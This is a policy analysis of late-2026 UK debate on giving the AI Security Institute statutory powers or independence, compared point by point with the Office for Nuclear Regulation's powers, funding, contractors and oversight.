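Ministers spoke about AI legislation several times in late 2026, but their main proposals would not give AISI a statutory basis. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures announced that day were more limited. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime to address AI risks, including systems that escape human control. It would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

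That Bill deals mainly with essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A rule on AI incidents in the same law might therefore apply to a hospital that uses an AI agent but not to the company that made it. This would depend largely on the wording, which ministers planned to work out with parliamentarians and technical experts.

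Burnham went further on 30 November and proposed four principles for an international agreement. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and he suggested they might work inside the companies' laboratories. He did not say that the experts would come from AISI or that British law would require companies to admit them. He hopes to reach the agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards.

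A law could make AISI a separate legal body, give it powers over developers, or do both. Separate legal status alone would make it harder for a prime minister to move or abolish AISI without asking Parliament, but developers could still refuse it access. Parliament could instead give the Cabinet Office powers to demand access and leave AISI as a directorate inside it. AISI would then see more models, but ministers would still control its budget, leaders and place in government.

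## How ONR and AISI compare on powers, evidence, money and staffing

A public body's reliance on outside experts and its independence from ministers can change separately. The two are easy to confuse here because ONR is a separate corporation that hires contractors, while AISI sits inside a department and does most of its work itself. In April 2014, ONR's inspectors moved from HSE to a new corporation and continued assessing safety cases under a different legal status. In 2018, ONR cut its framework suppliers from 28 to six, which changed who did some of its calculations but not ministers' power to direct it.

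A government could therefore give AISI ONR's independence without its contractors, or ONR's contractors without its independence.

### Both bodies rely mainly on their own staff

AISI may spend a larger share of its money on outside work than ONR does, even though ONR appears to rely more on contractors and AISI on its own staff. Technical support and external research together made up about 6% of ONR's operating spending in 2025/26. AISI publishes no comparable figure, but on a rough estimate its grants may have taken between 8% and 23% of its funding, not counting any contracts.

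AISI's grants pay for research, whereas most of ONR's framework spending supports a particular assessment or inspection. A regulator can also spend a small share of its budget on outside experts and still depend heavily on them in one discipline, as ONR does on GRS in reactor physics.

ONR's and AISI's staff differ more in what they do than in where they work. ONR's inspectors question evidence that a company has produced, whereas AISI's staff have to produce their own.

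| | ONR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information and refuse permission | Both | Neither |
| Who must produce the evidence | The dutyholder, in a safety case | AISI, by testing the model |
| Who pays | Mostly the nuclear industry | Taxpayers |
| Who can overrule the experts | Senior ONR staff; a minister only for exceptional national security reasons | Ministers control the institute; developers control the model |
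| Separation from a department that promotes the industry | Separate corporation with a sponsor that promotes nuclear power | Part of the department that leads on AI adoption in the civil service |
| Outside suppliers | Nine large firms on a framework | Individual partners and grant holders in a young market |
| Speed | Months or years for a major decision | Hours for one attempt, months to build a new test |

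### Demanding information and refusing permission

ONR can demand a company's records, whereas AISI has to ask for access, and in September 2026 AISI lost some of that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

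A request from the US government had been enough to interrupt access, which resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international AI safety work.

A developer can release a model even if it withholds that model from AISI, but a nuclear licensee that withholds evidence from ONR loses time and money. If the French government, EDF's majority owner at the time, had asked the company in 2018 to withhold its graphite inspection results from ONR, EDF could not have made its case for restarting Reactor 4 at Hunterston, and the reactor would have stayed shut.

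ONR can also apply pressure short of a refusal. In November 2025 it assessed Sellafield's cyber security against seven outcomes it had set, and moved the site from the highest level of regulatory attention to the middle one. ONR then agreed five more outcomes with Sellafield for the next two years, after which the site could return to routine attention. AISI can give a developer a similar list of weaknesses, but it has no formal way to keep pressing the developer to fix them.

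ONR's powers work partly because the reactors it regulates are in Britain and cannot be moved. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could probably still require developers to give AISI access to a model as a condition of selling it in Britain. That would give the largest developers a reason to cooperate, but it would not stop them from training models abroad, and some might release their models in Britain late or not at all.

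### Producing the evidence

If a licensee fails to show that its plant is safe enough, ONR can refuse permission without proving that the plant is dangerous. AISI, by contrast, has to find a danger before anyone has a reason to act. If it finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or AISI may have chosen the wrong task or stopped the attempt too early.

Developers do produce evidence of their own. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, called these commitments sensible but warned that not all would translate easily into law. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether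 it has stayed below them.

AISI also lacks a legal standard like ALARP. It can report that a model broke into a simulated network in every attempt, but no British law sets the test result at which a developer must stop. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten things missing from Britain's arrangements for AI, starting with definitions of acceptable harm. The list also includes safety evidence before release, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a duty to report incidents.

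The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act. This would shift the burden of proof towards developers. The law would need to include a test of how much prevention is enough, or a court would have to set one.

### Who pays and who has the last word

The nuclear industry paid 93% of ONR's income in 2025/26, while AISI is publicly funded. The Tony Blair Institute sees a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the testing and monitoring of AI, as is normal in many regulated sectors.

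Industry funding would protect AISI from a minister who wanted to cut its budget, but it would come from very few companies. If four developers shared AISI's £66 million equally, any two would provide half of it, close to the 56% of fee income that ONR gets from its two largest customers. Nuclear licensees have a legal duty to pay, but under a voluntary arrangement a developer in dispute with AISI could withhold both payment and access to its model. A levy therefore makes little sense unless the law requires developers to pay it.

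AISI has no equivalent of the Energy Act's limits on ministers. Ministers control its budget, leaders and priorities, but they have little to overrule because AISI doesn't approve or reject models. Developers decide whether to release them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about safety.

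The committee also wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide which risks society should accept. An arrangement like ONR's would allow this. Parliament and the courts settled how much safety nuclear companies owe the public, and inspectors apply that test to each plant. An AI law could likewise let politicians set the threshold and specialists judge whether individual models meet it.

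### Distance from the department that promotes the industry

Both bodies now answer to ministers who want more of what the bodies examine, since ONR's sponsorship passed to the energy department in August 2026. AISI sits in the Cabinet Office, close to the new AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office. The Cabinet Office says the taskforce's job is to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. A letter from the Commons science committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to the AI minister at both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the same minister speaks for both safety and trade.

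ONR has more protection from such pressure because it has a board and its own income, and it cannot be given directions in particular cases. AISI's directors can write to the Prime Minister, as they did in November, but ministers decide how to respond.

This closeness does less harm than it would at ONR, because AISI grants no permissions that a minister could demand. But it could influence what AISI chooses to test and publish. A department that wanted hospitals to adopt AI agents quickly might prefer research on foreign hackers to research on agents' mistakes. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

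### Suppliers and speed

Nine large firms are on ONR's framework, and most have done nuclear work for decades. The market for testing AI is much younger. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) described Britain's start-ups in AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe, secure and reliable) as fledgling, and found that most of the technologies needed research investment before they could operate at scale.

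Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the AI assurance sector at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have grown up around AISI. But assurance covers a wide range of work, and checking a bank's lending software takes different skills from testing whether an unreleased model can plan a cyber attack. Probably only a small fraction of the sector's firms could do AISI's hardest tests.

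AI also changes much faster than reactor designs. ONR expected the detailed assessment of the Rolls-Royce reactor to take 29 months, during which the design would change only in ways the company chose. In May 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate it would grow about 56-fold in 29 months (5.8 doublings). A reactor assessment can stay valid for ten years, whereas a finding that an AI model cannot do something may be useless by the time the next model appears.

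### One reactor calculation and one AI test

The confirmatory analysis for the Rolls-Royce reactor and AISI's December 2026 cyber test both use independent specialists to examine a company's product:

| | Reactor fault analysis | AI model test |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Question | Does the fuel stay cool enough after a fault? | Can the model break into a company network without help? |
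| Who produces the main result | Rolls-Royce SMR | AISI |
| Who checks it | GRS, by separate calculation, and ONR's fault studies inspector | AISI's own staff |
| Who decides | ONR, which can withhold its acceptance of the design | OpenAI, which controls release and safeguards |
| Who pays | Rolls-Royce SMR, through ONR's charges | Taxpayers |

AISI's role is closer to GRS's than to ONR's. Like a TSO, it does high-quality independent technical work, but no regulator turns its findings into decisions. If GRS found that the fuel would overheat, Rolls-Royce SMR would have to satisfy an inspector before its design could pass. But when AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could defeat its hardest network, OpenAI had no legal obligation to act.

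Comparing GRS's separate results with the company's can also expose a mistake in its reactor calculation. AISI had no second team's result to compare with its own when a setup mistake gave the models a head start in the AI test. A contractor that rebuilt and repeated a sample of tests might catch errors that AISI's staff miss.

Such a repeat would probably cost less than one for a reactor, because the computing is so cheap. Getting the second team access to the model would be the harder part.

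### Two ways to borrow from nuclear regulation

Some proposals for AI refer directly to nuclear regulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American plan, criticises the lack of an AI equivalent to the hazard categories that set required safeguards for nuclear facilities. It would have US agencies and national laboratories write a common hazard scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. More dangerous models would need stronger protection. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

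This nuclear model differs from ONR's mostly goal-based approach because its hazard scale tells a company which safeguards go with which level. The scale would be quicker to apply and would let a less expert examiner spot a missing safeguard, but it would also be easier to satisfy on paper.

The main difficulty with a hazard scale for AI models is measuring the hazard. An inspector can classify a fuel store largely by how much radioactive material it holds, but a model's hazard level would have to come from tests. AISI has found that the same model can do more when testers allow it more tokens. Two honest laboratories could therefore assign the same model different levels because they allowed it different numbers of tokens, so the scale would also have to specify the test conditions.

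A safety case works better for a product that nobody fully understands, because the company has to explain its uncertainty and the inspector can challenge the explanation. But ONR can check such arguments only because it has hundreds of specialists who can compare them with decades of engineering practice, and AI has much less settled practice to draw on.

Neither approach deals easily with open-weight models. ONR can order a reactor to shut down, but nobody can recall a model's files after thousands of people have copied them, so any decision to restrict such a model has to come before its release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps.

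### The case for separate status

Those who want to change AISI's position disagree about what it should become. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new oversight body with enforcement powers, but one that would regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

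The Tony Blair Institute wants Parliament to make AISI an independent technical body but not a regulator. It compares the proposed body to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, and to the National Data Guardian, a statutory adviser on health data who issues guidance and leaves enforcement to others. It argues that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and that regulatory powers would threaten this trust.

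Hunterston is some evidence against that fear. EDF shared its predictions and progress with ONR's inspectors before it applied to restart the reactor, although they had the power to keep it shut. But EDF needed ONR's permission, whereas an American developer that could do without the British market might share with a British regulator only what the law required.

The paper also argues from experience inside government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body on data and AI, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks this made it less effective. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office is a more recent example of how easily ministers can reorganise a body that has no Act of its own.

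AISI's finances would probably also be easier to follow if it were a separate body and published its own accounts, as ONR does. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to disclose more about its funding and spending.

If AISI stayed a technical body, another organisation could use its findings to make decisions. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. Dividing the work this way would copy the relationship between a nuclear regulator and its TSO, and would let AISI keep developers' trust. But the regulator would need its own specialists to judge AISI's work, and the two bodies would compete for the same scarce people.

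### The case for a supplier framework

Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closest to proposing a framework like ONR's. In their proposal, AISI would help define what a trustworthy testing firm must be able to do. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national body that accredits laboratories and inspectors, would then certify firms that met the requirements, giving public bodies a predictable list of suppliers. They have in mind critical infrastructure, where the government may insist on British testers.

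Firms on the proposed list of certified testers could sell to any department or company, whereas ONR chooses the suppliers on its framework and is the only customer that buys through it. Certification sets a minimum standard, while ONR ranks its bidders and appoints the best.

AISI could use such a list for its own work, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't go that far. Contractors could rerun old tests on each new model, try to reproduce a sample of AISI's results or provide a rare skill for a few weeks. Inspect would make this easier because several national institutes and independent testers already use it, and a contractor's test would run on AISI's computers with little adaptation. AISI's staff would then have more time to design new tests.

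Cavanaugh and Camilleri call those staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They think AISI should not become a research funder, but it announced 60 research grants in February. Handing over routine testing would also reduce the staff's workload.

### Can procurement keep up with AI?

The strongest practical objection to a framework is that AI could change faster than the framework can be set up. The Tony Blair Institute advises against fixing technical requirements in primary legislation because AI changes so quickly, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants more flexible regulation. The same reasoning applies to contracts. ONR's 2026 competition took five and a half months from tender to award. AISI's May estimate implies that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete would more than double in that time, so the skills in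 the specification might be out of date when the work began.

A framework partly solves this problem, because suppliers go through the slow competition once and individual orders are then quick. AISI could describe the skills it wants in broad terms and reopen the list of suppliers more often than ONR does.

However, AISI would still have to design new tests itself, because someone has to understand what the latest model can do before writing a specification for testing it. If that person could run the test in the same week, a contract only adds delay. Frameworks suit repeated work and extra capacity, but they work poorly for the initial testing of a new model.

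### Are there enough independent testers?

ONR had few bidders to choose from in 2022, and AISI could have even fewer for AI testing. The best firms are likely to work for AI developers too, and a firm that has helped a developer test its model should not then check the results for AISI.

Few people have the relevant experience, even outside the testing firms. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In the committee's letter to the AI minister, she called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts are too serious for withdrawing from the discussion to be enough. AISI would face that question with many of its suppliers.

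Advocates of outside testing reply that steady demand would create more firms. The Social Market Foundation recommends a programme of public and private investment to build up the industry. The Tony Blair Institute suggests advance market commitments, in which the government promises, before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a set standard. The larger number of bids for ONR's 2026 framework weakly supports the claim that steady demand creates more firms.

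Money would not give testing firms access to the unreleased models they need. A developer may trust AISI with its model but not a private company that also works for a rival. Each additional firm with access is another target for thieves. Contractors might have to work on AISI's premises and computers, which would protect the model but make them less independent.

### Does closeness to ministers help?

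Being part of the Cabinet Office may help AISI get access to models, which it has no power to demand, because a company that hopes for good relations with the prime minister has a reason to let the prime minister's institute test its models. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham described in November speaking directly to leading developers, including Anthropic, and said that some people in the AI industry thought governments needed to intervene.

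It is hard to establish how much political backing matters. AISI was already in the Cabinet Office when it lost access in September, so political backing did not prevent the interruption. British ministers may have helped to end it, but the published accounts do not make clear why the White House changed its mind. The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, argues that limited political control keeps AISI's relationship with industry productive.

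Separating from HSE let ONR pay more than HSE did, which is a reason to make AISI a separate body too, though AISI already recruits well despite its lower salaries. A separate body could offer higher pay and keep the early access to models that helps attract staff, but it might lose some influence on policy, which probably attracts them too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the government must protect both AISI's talent and its cooperation with companies, which is a reason to settle staff terms and access agreements before any transfer.

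### Independence without a law to enforce

ONR's independence matters because it protects decisions about licences and reactor restarts, whereas AISI makes no equivalent decisions. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). By mid-October 2026 the government had not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by then.

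Supporters of a separate AISI can fairly argue that independence would protect it when it publishes awkward findings, even if it has no powers. The Tony Blair Institute compares it with the National Physical Laboratory for this reason. But a measurement laboratory can buy or build most of what it measures, whereas AISI needs companies to hand over closed models before release, and legal independence would not have restored its access in September.

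Powers of access would have done more, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a British legal duty to weigh against the American request. They might still have complied with the request, and Britain would then have had to decide whether to keep their models off the market. Ministers have not committed to such powers. In September the AI minister told the chair of the business committee that the government was still considering the full range of potential interventions (Narayan, 2026).
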